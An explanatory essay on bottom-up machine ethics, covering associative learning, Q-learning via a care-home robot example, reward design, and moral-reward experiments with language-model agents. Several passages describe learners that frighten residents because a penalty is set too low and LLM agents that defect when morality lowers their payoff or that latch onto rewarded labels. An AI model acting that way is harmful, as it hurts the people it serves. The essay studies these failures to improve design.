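# Associative learning and behaviour-based robotics as routes to moral behaviour in machines

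## Building moral behaviour without moral rules

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines take moral considerations into account. Some researchers have looked for ways to do this without the rules that newcomers tend to think of first, usually the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's stories of the 1940s. One approach is associative learning, in which a machine might learn which acts to avoid from reward, punishment and the reactions of others. Psychologists use the term because experience strengthens or weakens the link between an act and its outcome. Another is behaviour-based robotics, in which a machine's conduct might emerge from many small control processes that run at once and compete to move its wheels and arms.

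A care home might use a robot to carry meals, laundry and medicines along its corridors. *Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) already mentioned hospital robot couriers and companies that were developing robots to assist the elderly. The staff's requirements sound easy to write down. The robot should wait behind a resident who walks slowly, avoid startling anyone, and respond when someone cries out.

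A robot that carries trays in a care home might be given the rule "never overtake a resident who is walking", but the rule would soon need exceptions. If a man has stopped to look out of the window, the robot should be able to pass him. An exception for people standing still, however, would also let it pass a woman with a walking frame who has paused for breath, just as she sets off again. Another resident might wave the robot on because having it close behind makes her hurry. The robot might also need to overtake someone because it is carrying an inhaler that another person needs urgently.

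The rule "sound a chime when approaching from behind" works no better. The chime wakes a man dozing in a corridor chair, and a deaf resident doesn't hear it. "Stop and call a nurse if someone cries out" also causes problems, because one resident with dementia calls out for most of the day and cries also come from the television. If the robot ought to go towards the cry, the quickest route may lead past the woman with the frame. Two rules then conflict, and somebody has to write a third to rank them. Allen and colleagues ask, more generally, whether a good multipurpose robot should rush to a stranger's aid if that delays its owner's tasks.

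Rules written by moral philosophers have the same problem. In *Towards the Ethical Robot*, Gips (1991) took Bernard Gert's ten moral rules, which include "keep your promise" and "don't cause pain", and imagined a robot that makes a promise and then finds that keeping it would hurt someone. Gert allows a rule to be broken when an impartial rational person could publicly advocate allowing it, which Gips found reasonable but hard to implement. In *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, Wallach (2007) drew a similar lesson from Asimov, that a robot would need to store the exceptions to the laws and a good deal of knowledge about human motives to apply them properly.

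Rules might still be enough for a robot in a single building, where a patient engineer could write forty exceptions. A review of Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes a good case for rules. A special-purpose robot may need only a narrow morality, which is easier to specify than the general human kind, and explicit principles leave reasons that people can read. Designers can also avoid some problems by keeping people and machines apart. A lift never has to choose whom to hit, because it travels in a shaft. A care home could likewise run its robot at night or give it a separate lane. But where the robot has to share the corridor, exceptions keep turning up. Wallach and Allen warn that a machine with an incomplete list of rules will fail in situations the list doesn't cover, a line that Grinnell College's *Top-Down Morality* sets for class discussion.

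### Acting as if

A robot that handled all this well would be an artificial moral agent, a term Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser coined in 2000 for a machine built to act as a moral agent would, whether or not it is one in the full sense. In *Artificial Morality*, Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005) made building such machines a principal goal of the discipline. Engineers can work towards that goal before anyone has settled whether a robot can have free will. A year later, the same three authors admitted that they disagreed about whether computers could have minds, but said that how to make machines behave acceptably didn't depend on the answer.

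Wallach distinguishes two grades of moral behaviour in machines. The designers of a simple machine in a limited setting may foresee every choice it will face and build in the right response to each, which he calls operational morality. Once a machine has more autonomy and more sensitivity to what matters morally around it, the designers can no longer foresee all its choices. It then needs functional morality, a capacity to assess and respond to moral challenges for itself. Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011), in *Consciousness and Ethics*, count a system as functionally moral if it can evaluate whether the actions open to it are safe, appropriate and acceptable to society.

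The word "evaluate" can be read strictly or loosely. A robot that simply slows down whenever something warm and moving comes within a metre evaluates its situation only on the loose reading. That reading suits the methods discussed here, because it makes functional morality the ability to adjust one's actions to moral considerations, which an observer judges by what the system does. Whether this ability is enough to call a system "moral" is a separate dispute.

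In *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics*, the philosopher James Moor (2006) instead sorted machines by what is inside them. He described implicit ethical agents, such as cash machines and autopilots, which behave safely because engineers have built constraints into them. Explicit ethical agents represent ethical principles and reason about them. His other two classes are machines whose use merely has ethical consequences, and full ethical agents on the model of adult humans. The care-home robot would be an implicit agent if it had a speed limiter, and an explicit one if it stored a principle about harm and had a procedure for applying it.

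A robot that has learned to hang back does not fit neatly into this scheme. If it contains only link strengths, and nothing that represents harm or duty, it looks more like the cash machine. But no engineer put the constraint there, and further experience may change it. Such a robot could be functionally moral to a high degree, in the loose sense, without any explicit ethics.

### What makes a design bottom-up

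In *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, Wallach, Franklin and Allen (2010) carefully distinguish between top-down and bottom-up approaches, though they call the distinction helpful but somewhat simplistic. A top-down approach begins with an ethical theory or a set of rules. The designer works out what it would take to compute the theory, then builds algorithms and subsystems to do so. The starting point could be utilitarianism, Kant's categorical imperative, the Ten Commandments or Asimov's laws.

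A bottom-up approach produces acceptable behaviour through learning, development, evolution or interacting parts. It may also use a moral theory, but only "as a way of specifying the task for the system", not as the control structure that determines what the machine does next. A hybrid approach combines this kind of behaviour with explicit principles or constraints, and Wallach and colleagues expected that the field would eventually need one.

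Suppose a utilitarian writes the care-home robot's reward function, the formula that scores each outcome while the robot learns. The result could be called top-down, because every score comes from a moral theory, or bottom-up, because the robot learned its behaviour.

Gips's paper sets out four things a robot needs to reason from consequences: a description of the situation, a list of possible actions, a prediction of what each action would lead to, and a way of evaluating the predicted results. The evaluation has the form Σ wᵢpᵢ, where pᵢ is the good or harm that comes to person i and wᵢ is the weight that person gets. A utilitarian gives everybody the same weight.

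Suppose the robot is carrying a cup of tea to someone else and is behind a slow walker. With invented numbers and both weights at 1, waiting scores −1, because it does the walker no harm and causes the tea drinker 1 unit of annoyance. Overtaking gets the tea there on time, but one time in three it startles the walker, which counts as 6 units of harm. Its average score is therefore −2, so waiting is the better option.

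An engineer could program the robot to add up people's welfare at every encounter, which would be a top-down design. Alternatively, she could do the sum herself after each practice run, based on what actually happened, and give the robot only the score. Over many runs, the link between "slow person ahead" and "wait" grows stronger than the link to "overtake", and the robot then waits without calculating anyone's welfare. This is bottom-up by Wallach and colleagues' definition, because the theory is used to specify the task but not to control the robot.

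The two robots behave alike until somebody changes the theory. If the manager decides the tea drinker should count three times as much, waiting scores −3 and overtaking still scores −2. The calculating robot then overtakes at the next encounter, while the trained one keeps waiting until further training changes its links.

Some designs fall in between. A robot might learn from experience what its actions lead to, then score each predicted outcome with the utilitarian sum before it moves. Its knowledge is learned, but its control structure includes the theory, so "hybrid" seems the fairest label. Nao, a small humanoid that Anderson and Anderson (2010) presented as the first robot programmed with an ethical principle, is a similar case. They propose that AI techniques can extract such principles from particular cases of acceptable behaviour. But a system is bottom-up in the sense used here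 only if it doesn't consult a moral theory when it acts, so a robot that acts on a learned principle doesn't qualify.

Definitions of a bottom-up system vary across the field, and the same people have defined it differently at different times. Wallach's 2007 article describes the goal of such a system, if it has one, as more of an ideal to be discovered. The utilitarian's reward function doesn't fit that description, since she wrote down her ideal before the robot moved. The 2010 definition includes it and seems better, because almost any system that learns from reward needs somebody to decide beforehand what to reward. A bottom-up design can therefore favour one moral view as much as a set of rules can, and if the utilitarian has left something out of the reward function, the robot won't take it into account when learning.

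### Where the idea came from

Alan Turing suggested in 1950 that programmers might do better to simulate a child's mind and then educate it than to simulate an adult's. He was writing about intelligence rather than morals, but Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* quotes him in its chapter on bottom-up approaches. *W. Wallach and C. Allen's Moral Machines*, Zeringue's (2008) note on the book, explains why. People become moral agents by learning and developing in nurturing surroundings, with a capacity that evolution gave them, and a machine might acquire moral behaviour in a similar way.

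Gips connected ethics with learning machines in 1991, near the end of a paper that mostly asks which ethical theories could be programmed. He remarks that Aristotle's ethics seems to fit well with connectionism, the branch of AI that trains networks of simple connected units. Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just acts, through habit and practice more than through instruction. A network also gets its skill from training, without being taught an abstract theory, and both approaches emphasise the immediate and the perceptual. This similarity doesn't yet show that the method would work. In the passage Gips quotes, lawmakers make citizens good by training them in good habits, so someone must already know which habits are good, and whoever trains a network must know this too.

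The terms "top-down" and "bottom-up" came later. Allen (2010), in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems*, recalls that he came to the subject from the philosophy of science and animal cognition, and began by asking whether theories such as Kant's or Bentham's could be computed. He says this became the "top down" approach in *Moral Machines* (2009), his book with Wallach, though the phrase is already in the subtitle of the 2005 paper. Allen, Smit and Wallach examined the limits of both approaches in that paper and again in 2008. By the time the book appeared, Wallach and Allen had concluded that top-down theorising was computationally unworkable for real-time decisions.

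Their alternatives were fairly tentative. The 2006 article lists associative learning, along with genetic algorithms, among strategies whose effectiveness nobody could yet judge. A year later, Wallach wrote that one could "theoretically" develop some form of moral education for an associative learning platform. He added that engineers might educate one machine and copy its software to the others instead of educating each one. On behaviour-based robots, he followed the roboticist Rodney Brooks. In Brooks's machines, sensors and processors spread through the body trigger simple responses directly, without calculating each action from an internal model of the world. Wallach thought this showed the importance of having a body, which he believed also matters to morality.

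None of these writings reports a robot that acquired moral behaviour in either way. *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, a 2009 article in Philosophy Now, described the whole field as philosophical reflections "peppered with a few experiments". Allen and colleagues had also pointed out that although the developmental approach might be the most practicable, bringing up children is not a very reliable way to produce moral human beings. Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016) still proposed that robots could learn right and wrong through their bodies and their interactions with other agents.

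### Two methods and a third

Associative learning and behaviour-based robotics are both bottom-up approaches, but neither requires the other. Associative learning changes links through experience. With it, the care-home robot waits behind the slow walker because overtaking went together with a cry or a scolding in the past. A behaviour-based robot may wait from its first day without having learned anything. One process connects "something moving close ahead" to "slow down", another connects "clear floor" to "go forward", and its engineer gave slowing down priority.

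Building a behaviour-based robot also involves learning, in a way. Wallach points out that when people build a system from the bottom up, the learning can be the system's own or that of the engineer, who watches the machine fail, adjusts a setting and tries again. If a robot barges past a resident, one looks for the cause in what it met in training and what followed if it is a learning robot, or in its parts and how they combine if it is behaviour-based. Designers can also combine the two approaches, for instance by letting experience adjust which process takes priority.

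Artificial evolution is a third bottom-up method, in which no individual robot has to learn anything and nobody has to design the parts by hand. The engineer starts with a population of varied control programs, runs and scores each one, discards the worst and copies the rest with small random changes, over many generations. Peter Danielson and others have used simulated evolution to study how social values emerge among artificial agents. It is difficult to decide how to score moral behaviour. In a second article of the same year, Wallach (2007) asked how anyone would specify the survival of the "most moral", and observed that greed may be essential to evolution. Evolution can also be combined with learning. *Artificial Moral Cognition*, by Howard and Muntean, uses evolutionary computation and neural networks to model a moral agent that learns patterns from data instead of following rules.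 For the care home, the decisive objection is probably the practical one that evolution needs a great many failures, and nobody would let failing robots practise on frail residents. The failures would have to happen in simulation, and Wallach and Allen caution that decision-making that evolved in a virtual environment won't necessarily work well in the physical world.

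## How a machine can learn to avoid harm from reward and punishment

The simplest kind of associative learning is classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another. Ivan Pavlov's dogs heard a sound before they got food, and after enough pairings they salivated at the sound alone. Animals can learn fear the same way. A rat that hears a tone before each electric shock soon freezes at the tone.

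For the care-home robot, the tone could be a range reading that shows a resident is within half a metre, and the shock a signal that the resident is distressed. Getting such a signal from real people is a separate problem, so for now this example assumes a reliable sensor that outputs −1 whenever a resident flinches or cries out, and 0 otherwise.

### How a link grows, and what can block it

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for how much an animal learns from each pairing. In a slightly simplified form, it is:

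ΔV = α(λ − ΣV)

V is the strength of the link between a cue and the outcome, and ΔV is the change in that strength. λ is the actual outcome, ΣV is the sum of the predictions from all the cues present, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The difference between the actual and predicted outcomes, λ − ΣV, is the prediction error. When it is zero, the animal learns nothing from the outcome.

Suppose the robot starts with a link of 0 and a learning rate of 0.3. On its first close pass it receives −1, so the error is −1 and the link moves three tenths of that amount, to −0.30. On the second pass the error is −0.70, and the link moves to −0.51. The next three passes take it to −0.66, −0.76 and −0.83. A higher rate would make learning faster but more erratic. At 0.9, one bad pass would take the link from 0 to −0.90, and one harmless pass would then bring it back to −0.09.

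Because the formula sums the predictions from all the cues present, the robot learns little about a new cue when an old one already predicts most of the outcome, even if the new cue is the one that matters. Suppose that the residents who flinched all used walking frames, and that the frame mattered because someone leaning on one can't easily step aside. The robot couldn't detect frames, so the engineers now add a camera that can. On the sixth close pass both cues are present, but closeness already predicts −0.83. The error is only −0.17, so the frame gains 0.3 × −0.17, or about −0.05. More passes of the same kind barely help, because the two cues split the remaining error and the frame's link never gets beyond about −0.08. If the camera had been there from the beginning, each cue would have ended up at −0.50.

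Psychologists call this blocking. Leon Kamin demonstrated it in the late 1960s with rats that had learned to fear a noise. When he added a light to the noise and followed both with a shock, the rats learned almost nothing about the light. Blocking is often useful because it stops an animal from fearing everything present when something bad happens. In the corridor, though, it makes the robot hang back from a nurse it could safely pass and predict almost no harm from passing a frame user at sixty centimetres.

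More varied experience corrects this. If the robot passes close to someone without a frame and that person doesn't mind, the link from closeness weakens from −0.88 to −0.62, which allows the frame's link to strengthen the next time a frame user flinches. What the robot learns to avoid therefore depends on whom it meets and in what order, and it can easily learn to avoid a proxy cue, a feature that merely accompanied the one that matters.

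### From predicting harm to avoiding it

A Rescorla–Wagner link can predict distress at every close pass, but nothing in the rule connects that prediction to the wheels, so the robot could still drive on. In reinforcement learning, the robot learns which actions to take by trying them and finding which bring the most reward over time. Researchers set up the problem with states (the situations the robot can tell apart), actions, and a reward, which is a number that follows each action. A policy specifies an action for every state.

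One common method is Q-learning. As Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, describe it, the agent keeps a table with a number for each action in each state, and updates the table as rewards come in. The standard update is:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ is the state the robot ends up in. The term with "max" is the highest value in the table for s′. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The brackets again contain a prediction error, but this one includes the value of the next state, so earlier actions can gain value from what follows them. If waiting at the lift has gained a high value because a delivered tray follows it, then turning towards the lift gains some of that value on a later run. The table never records which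 state an action leads to, which makes this model-free learning.

Put the robot behind a slow walker again, with new invented numbers. Waiting earns 0. Pushing past saves time worth +2, and in 30% of cases it also causes distress worth −5. If the encounter ends there, the term with γ drops out and the value of pushing past drifts towards its average reward:

2 − 0.3 × 5 = +0.5

The robot therefore learns to push past, even though the distress sensor and the learning rule both work correctly and the penalty arrives in almost one case in three. It learns to wait only if the penalty exceeds 2 ÷ 0.3, or about 6.67. At a penalty of 6.6, the average reward for pushing past is +0.02 and a fully trained robot pushes past everybody, while at 6.7 the average is −0.01 and the robot waits for everybody.

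Learning is less steady than one would expect from these averages. With a learning rate of 0.1, a harmless first try raises the value of pushing past from 0 to 0.20, and a second try that causes distress lowers it to −0.12. A robot that always chose the action with the higher value would then wait every time, having tried pushing past only twice. Engineers usually prevent this by making the learner occasionally pick an action at random. This does no harm in a computer game, but in a corridor it means that the robot will occasionally startle a resident in order to test whether pushing past is still a bad choice.

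### Who decides what a fright costs

The engineer who set the penalty for a fright at −5 probably didn't mean to let the robot frighten people. The penalty is larger than the reward of 2 for a quick trip, but it cancels the reward from only 2.5 quick trips. The robot makes 3.3 quick trips for every fright, so the rewards still outweigh the penalty. Choosing the size of a reward is an ethical decision, even if the engineer thinks of it as tuning.

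The discount factor, γ, also affects what the robot learns. If γ is 0.9 and the resident only becomes distressed ten steps after the robot has passed, the penalty for that distress is reduced to about 0.35 of its full size. It would have to exceed 19 before discounting for the robot to learn to wait.

The choice of states also affects what the robot learns. The 30% might be an average over nurses, who mind in 10% of cases, and frame users, who mind in 50%, if the robot meets equal numbers of each. With the same penalty of 5, a robot that can tell them apart learns a value of +1.5 for pushing past a nurse and −0.5 for pushing past a frame user. It overtakes the nurse and waits for the frame user, which is roughly what the staff wanted. A better camera would help more here than a bigger penalty, because a robot that can't distinguish the two groups would only learn to wait for everyone.

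Most researchers in this area build ethics into the reward function. Vishwanath and colleagues searched seven databases for work on reinforcement learning and machine ethics published before January 2024. From 605 results, they kept either 62 or 48 articles (their review gives both numbers). They list 22 articles that change the reward function and 8 that change the policy. Most of the articles did not state whose ethics the agent was supposed to learn, and the reviewers urge researchers to report their own ethical assumptions. They also warn against "anecdotal ethics", which is based on the moral sensitivities of whoever develops the system.

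Naming a moral theory would make the choice visible but wouldn't settle it. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman accept that one could train an agent by rewarding what a theory such as utilitarianism counts as correct. But because people still disagree widely about the nature of morality, Ecoffet and Lehman take up a proposal from moral philosophy that ethical behaviour requires acting under moral uncertainty. A crude way to do this in the care home would be to average the possible penalties, weighted by how likely the manager thinks each is to be right. If she thinks 5 and 8 are equally likely, the average is 6.5 and the robot pushes past. If she thinks 8 is 60% likely, the average is 6.8 and the robot waits. This assumes that both penalties are on the same scale of harm, which rival moral theories may not share.

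#### Asking, or watching what people do

Another response is to leave the reward unspecified and let the machine find it out. *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making* (Abel, MacGlashan and Littman, 2016) treats the true ethical reward as a hidden fact about the world, which an agent can investigate like any other. Its first test is Cake or Death, a deliberately absurd puzzle by Stuart Armstrong. The agent doesn't know whether it is ethical to bake a cake for one person or to kill three people, and assigns each possibility a probability of 0.5. Baking is worth 1 if baking is right, killing is worth 3 if killing is right, and the wrong choice is worth 0. Baking at once therefore has an expected value of 0.5, and killing at once has an expected value of 1.5. Asking a companion which is right and then doing it has an expected value of 2, so the agent asks.

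This is sensible, but if nobody is there to ask, the agent kills, because the puzzle assigns a value of zero to wrongly killing three people. Changing that value to −10 would lower the expected value of killing to −3.5.

The result of their other test, Burning Room, also depends on the numbers. A person asks a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The short route goes through the flames and has a 70% chance of destroying the robot. The long route is safe for the robot, but there is a 5% chance that the object burns first. The robot doesn't know whether the person values the object or the robot more, and can ask for a penalty of 0.5 to its reward. Abel and colleagues conclude that if there is a fire, the robot should ask.

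By the paper's own figures, however, whether the robot should ask depends on what it already believes about the person's preference. The long route is worth 5.7 whatever the person prefers. Asking is worth at most 5.2 if the person prefers the robot and 6.0 if they prefer the object. At even odds that averages 5.6, so the robot does slightly better to take the long route without asking. It should ask only if it thinks there is at least about a 63% chance that the person prefers the object. If asking reduced the value by 0.3 instead of 0.5, it would be the better choice at even odds too.

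Abel and colleagues worked with planners that already had a model of what each action led to, and the agents in both puzzles had nothing to learn except the person's preference. The approach has one clear advantage over random exploration, which is that the agent doesn't take actions that could bring a large penalty just for the information. It would not, for example, perform horrible medical experiments on people to find out whether such experiments are unethical. But somebody must first give the agent the belief that such experiments might bring a large penalty.

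Records of people's ordinary behaviour might supply the missing values with less effort. In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin (2017) assumed that most people behave ethically most of the time, whatever they are doing. Their method turns the agent's learned values into probabilities of each action and compares them with those in a record of human behaviour. The agent gets a penalty for an action that people almost never take if it is more likely than they are to take it, and a bonus for an action that people nearly always take if it is less likely than they are to take it. Both grow with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

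In one experiment, a robot crossed a room of 10 by 10 squares to fetch milk. The task reward was 20 for reaching the milk and −1 for every other step. The room also contained 16 babies, five of them crying, but they did not affect the task reward. There are 48,620 shortest routes, so the robot could often avoid running over babies without taking longer. With the extra rewards, it learned to comfort more crying babies and run over fewer quiet ones. In a driving task, the method greatly reduced the number of injured cats the car hit, without significantly changing the number of collisions with other cars. In a third task, the car had to rescue elderly people with dementia stranded in traffic. With the method, it rescued many more of them, but its driving score was slightly lower.

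Wu and Lin simulated the "human" record in all three tasks, using random movements that followed ethical rules of their own, such as comforting a nearby crying baby with a probability of 0.95. The experiments therefore show that a learner can absorb rules from behaviour that follows them, but not that real shoppers or drivers would follow them. In the rescue task, the car picks people up by driving through the squares they occupy. The same movement counts as harm when a cat is in the square, and the learner can distinguish the two cases only by using the record.

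Most researchers in the field have tested their methods on problems of about this size. Examples in the 2024 review include a Pac-Man that should not eat ghosts because it is vegan, and a game in which agents should put rubbish in a bin instead of throwing it at each other. Teams seldom used the same test, and they generally compared their systems with ones that had no ethics, so it is hard to say which method works best.

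### Do people learn morals this way?

The comparison with bringing up a child has some support in psychology. A child who hits another child soon sees the other child cry and gets scolded, and hitting comes to feel wrong in itself.

In *Models of morality*, the neuroscientist Molly Crockett (2013) set out a theory with three systems. A model-based system builds a tree of what each action would lead to and searches it for the best outcome. A model-free system stores a value for each action in each kind of situation, based on how that action has turned out before. A Pavlovian system consists of reflexes to approach signs of something good and to withdraw or freeze at signs of something bad. Each system adds weight for or against an action, and the combined weight determines what the person does.

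An experiment with rats shows how model-free learning differs from foresight. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then feed it until it loses interest in eating and put it back in the box. Under some conditions it keeps pressing, because the value has become attached to pressing itself and no longer depends on wanting the food. The trained care-home robot that kept waiting after the manager changed her priorities had the same limitation.

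Crockett uses the theory to explain people's judgments about the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five workers unless a large man falls in front of it from a footbridge. People are much less willing to approve of pushing him than of dropping him through a trapdoor with a switch, although he dies and the five live either way. Judged by its foreseeable outcome, the sacrifice is better in both cases. But pushing people has led to bad results in the past and flipping switches has not, so model-free evaluation counts against the push. The prospect of physical violence may also set off a stronger Pavlovian urge to do nothing.

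Hardly anyone has direct experience of pushing a man off a bridge, but Crockett suggests that model-free values can also come from watching others, from instruction, or from practice runs that the model-based system simulates. A family of algorithms called Dyna already lets machines learn from simulated practice. A robot could use this method to acquire an aversion to a harmful action without first hurting anyone, provided its simulation included the harm.

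Perhaps the most direct evidence that people attach negative value to acts themselves comes from experiments on pretend violence. When volunteers hit a plastic baby doll against a table or fired a fake gun at an experimenter, their blood vessels constricted more than when they watched somebody else do the same things. They knew no one would get hurt, so they seem to have been reacting to the act rather than to an outcome they expected.

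The brain evidence that Crockett cites fits the theory but is less specific. Cases like the push activate the medial prefrontal cortex, and patients with damage there are more likely to approve of the push. Stress shifts people from model-based to model-free control and makes them more inclined to reject the sacrifice. Raising serotonin has a similar effect on judgement, but Crockett attributes it to the Pavlovian system, which doesn't learn its responses. The medial prefrontal cortex also seems to combine model-free and model-based values, so activity there can't show which of them produced a judgement. Not all moral aversions come from punishment, since the aversion to incest between siblings appears to be partly innate.

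A machine also needs foresight to weigh five lives against one, or to notice that an act which usually hurts people would help them today. Crockett proposes that people's search through the tree of possible outcomes tends to stop at the first terrible one. If diverting a trolley kills a man on a side track as a side effect, his death is on a separate branch from the rescue of the five, and dropping that branch makes diverting the trolley look better. If his body has to stop the trolley, the rescue comes after his death on the same branch, so both are dropped. This might explain why people judge harm as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect.

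People also seem to need controlled thought to condemn harmful omissions fully, perhaps because model-free values in the brain attach mostly to actions rather than omissions. A robot need not have this weakness. "Drive on past the person on the floor" can be listed in a Q-table like any other action, and the robot will learn a low value for it if the designer penalises it.

### Moral rewards for language models

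More recent work has moved from small tables to large language models. These models are trained on a great deal of text about morality, but this training doesn't always determine what they do. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) put language-model agents into repeated games where the moral choice was explicit. The agents often failed to make that choice, particularly when it lowered their payoff.

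Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, tried to change such behaviour with explicit moral rewards. They trained Gemma2-2b-it, a small open model from Google, on the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and these are the points:

| Model's move | Opponent's move | Points for the model | Points for both together |
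|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 6 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 4 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | 4 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 2 |

The prompt labelled the moves "action1" and "action2" and showed the points and the previous round, without mentioning cooperation or the name of the game. The model had to answer with one of the two words and lost 6 points for any other answer. Each training run had 1,000 episodes, and the researchers averaged the results over five runs. In the main experiments, the opponent was either a second model in training or a fixed program called tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move.

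They compared four rewards. The selfish reward was the model's own points, and the utilitarian reward was both players' points added together. The deontological reward, based on a duty instead of on results, was −3 whenever the model defected against an opponent who had just cooperated, and 0 otherwise. The last reward combined the model's own points with that penalty.

The arithmetic is similar to the robot's. Within a single round, defecting always earns the model 1 point more than cooperating, whatever the opponent does. A penalty of 3 outweighs that gain, but a penalty of 0.5 would not. Under the utilitarian reward, cooperating always adds 2 to the total.

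Against a tit-for-tat opponent, the selfish model learned to defect. The deontological model learned almost never to defect against a cooperator, and came to cooperate in general, although its reward didn't require this. The utilitarian model learned mutual cooperation. The model with the combined reward cooperated about half the time overall but still avoided defecting against a cooperator. Tennant and colleagues also trained models on the selfish reward for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for another 500. The second stage undid much of the selfishness, and in later tests these models played much like those trained only on moral rewards.

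It is harder to tell what the models had learned. The researchers tested them on four other games, with the actions relabelled "action3" and "action4". The deontological model almost always followed its norm. The utilitarian model kept cooperating, even in a game where both players get 4 points if they both defect and only 1 if they both cooperate. A utilitarian should defect in that game, because mutual defection gives a total of 8 points instead of 2. The model had apparently learned that cooperating is good, but not why it was good in the first game.

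Some of the learning was even shallower. When the researchers kept the original labels but swapped their meanings, each model went on choosing the word that had been rewarded in training, so the selfish model appeared very moral and the moral ones appeared less so. Reversing both the rows and the columns of the points table had a similar effect. When the prompt instead described an everyday situation, such as choosing whether to help a flatmate clean the house, the choices moved closer to chance but still leaned in the direction of the training. The researchers also instructed the untrained model to follow each moral view, but it couldn't reliably answer with one of the permitted words. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a more capable model would need the rewards.

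A model can also learn such conduct by imitation. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), Lu, Chen and Hansen took formulas from economics for a selfish player and a moral one, computed each player's best moves in a similar game, and trained GPT-4o to imitate them. The designer still has to choose the formula. *MoralReason* (2025) criticises both projects for staying within narrow game scenarios. It adds that Tennant and colleagues' long training and the similarity between their training and test games make it difficult to show that the model generalises, a criticism the swapped labels support.

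A newer study, *Pedagogical Games*, tested generalisation to tasks less similar to the training. It gave moral rewards only in games about numbers that contained no moral language. In the best case, this training reduced a model's harmful actions by 35% in interactive environments unrelated to the games. This is better evidence that something broader than a label can carry over. However, the reduction occurred only when the game's difficulty matched the model's ability, and only with repeated public goods games, in which several players decide how much to put into a common pot. Two-player games of reciprocity, the family that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma, did not produce the effect.

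## Learning from other people's distress and approval

In the examples so far, an engineer set the penalty for frightening someone, and the robot's conduct depended on the size of that penalty. She could instead use the reactions of the people around the robot as its rewards and punishments. Residents cry out when hurt, and they also frown, scold or say thank you. The robot could learn from these reactions which acts to avoid, without anyone listing them. The engineer would still have to decide that a cry counts as bad, and how bad it is compared with a late tray.

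### How a victim's distress might inhibit violence

In 1995 the psychologist James Blair proposed that people have a violence inhibition mechanism, which makes an attacker stop when the victim shows distress. Ethologists had described something similar in animals. A dog winning a fight, for example, usually stops biting when its opponent bares its throat. Blair's theory treats the mechanism as innate and, as Metapsychology's *The Psychopath* explains, shared by many mammals. A 2024 review, *Deficits in emotional cognition among individuals with conduct disorder*, describes two stages, in which the attacker perceives the distress and then stops moving. It cites evidence that a sad face can halt children's aggression.

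The theory uses classical conditioning to explain how people learn not to start an attack, since stopping one that has already begun doesn't teach them this. The victim's distress corresponds to the electric shock, and the act that caused it corresponds to the tone. After enough pairings, just thinking about hitting someone triggers the urge to withdraw.

Learning from other people's distress could explain how children come to separate moral rules from conventions. Hitting a waiter is a moral offence because it hurts him, while wearing pyjamas to a restaurant only breaks a custom. According to Blair, healthy children draw this distinction from the age of 39 months, and people draw it across cultures. On his theory, children don't need to be taught the distinction, because hitting someone produces a crying victim and wearing pyjamas does not.

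The theory also predicts that psychopaths, if they lack the mechanism, should have trouble telling the two kinds of offence apart. Blair tested this and found that adult psychopaths typically judged the pyjamas and the blow to be equally forbidden. This fits the idea that they had memorised the rules without feeling any difference between them, but offenders who wanted to look reformed might also have condemned every offence.

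Later evidence is mixed. Several studies that used standard moral dilemmas found that psychopathy did not impair judgements about harming victims. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that such dilemmas test abstract principles, which a person can apply without any feeling for the victim. In its study, members of the public judged causing distress and causing physical harm separately, and psychopathic traits did affect their judgements. *Psychophysiology of facial emotion recognition in psychopathy dimensions and oxytocin's role*, a review of emotion recognition, reports that psychopathy generally goes with weaker affective empathy (sharing another person's feelings), but that the evidence on cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) is inconsistent.

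Blair (2005), in *Applying a cognitive neuroscience perspective to the disorder of psychopathy*, reviewed his mechanism alongside three rival explanations, including damage to the frontal lobes and a weak sense of fear. In his later account, psychopathy impairs decisions based on reward and punishment in general, including moral ones. If so, psychopaths may learn poorly from many kinds of bad outcome, and their behaviour is weaker evidence for a mechanism specific to distress.

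An engineer can build the mechanism whether or not people have it. From its first day, the care-home robot would stop and back away when someone cried out, and each cry would strengthen the link between closeness and distress, as in the earlier calculations. The built-in stop has an advantage over a penalty alone because it limits harm while the robot is still learning.

### Learning by watching others

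Blair's mechanism teaches an agent about harm that the agent itself causes. Balkenius and colleagues start from a scene in which a robot watches one agent hit another, who cries out. At a minimum, they want the robot to respond with an appropriate emotion, such as anger or compassion, and to recognise who caused the harm. It should then reproach the attacker and perhaps get in the way of the next blow.

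The robot would detect the victim's reaction from cries, facial expressions, posture and possibly pupil size. It wouldn't need language, because the pitch of a voice carries a good deal of emotional information and people everywhere make similar sounds of pain.

For the robot's own emotions, they borrow a scheme from the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls. Hope is the expectation of something good, and fear is the expectation of something bad. Frustration follows when the good thing doesn't happen, and relief follows when the bad thing doesn't. The robot's emotional state E is a list of four numbers in that order, none of them negative, and its valence V is how pleasant the state is overall:

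V(E) = hope − fear − frustration + relief

The last two signs are reversed in the published article, which would make frustration pleasant and relief unpleasant. This must be a mistake, because the text beside the equation describes relief as positive and frustration as negative.

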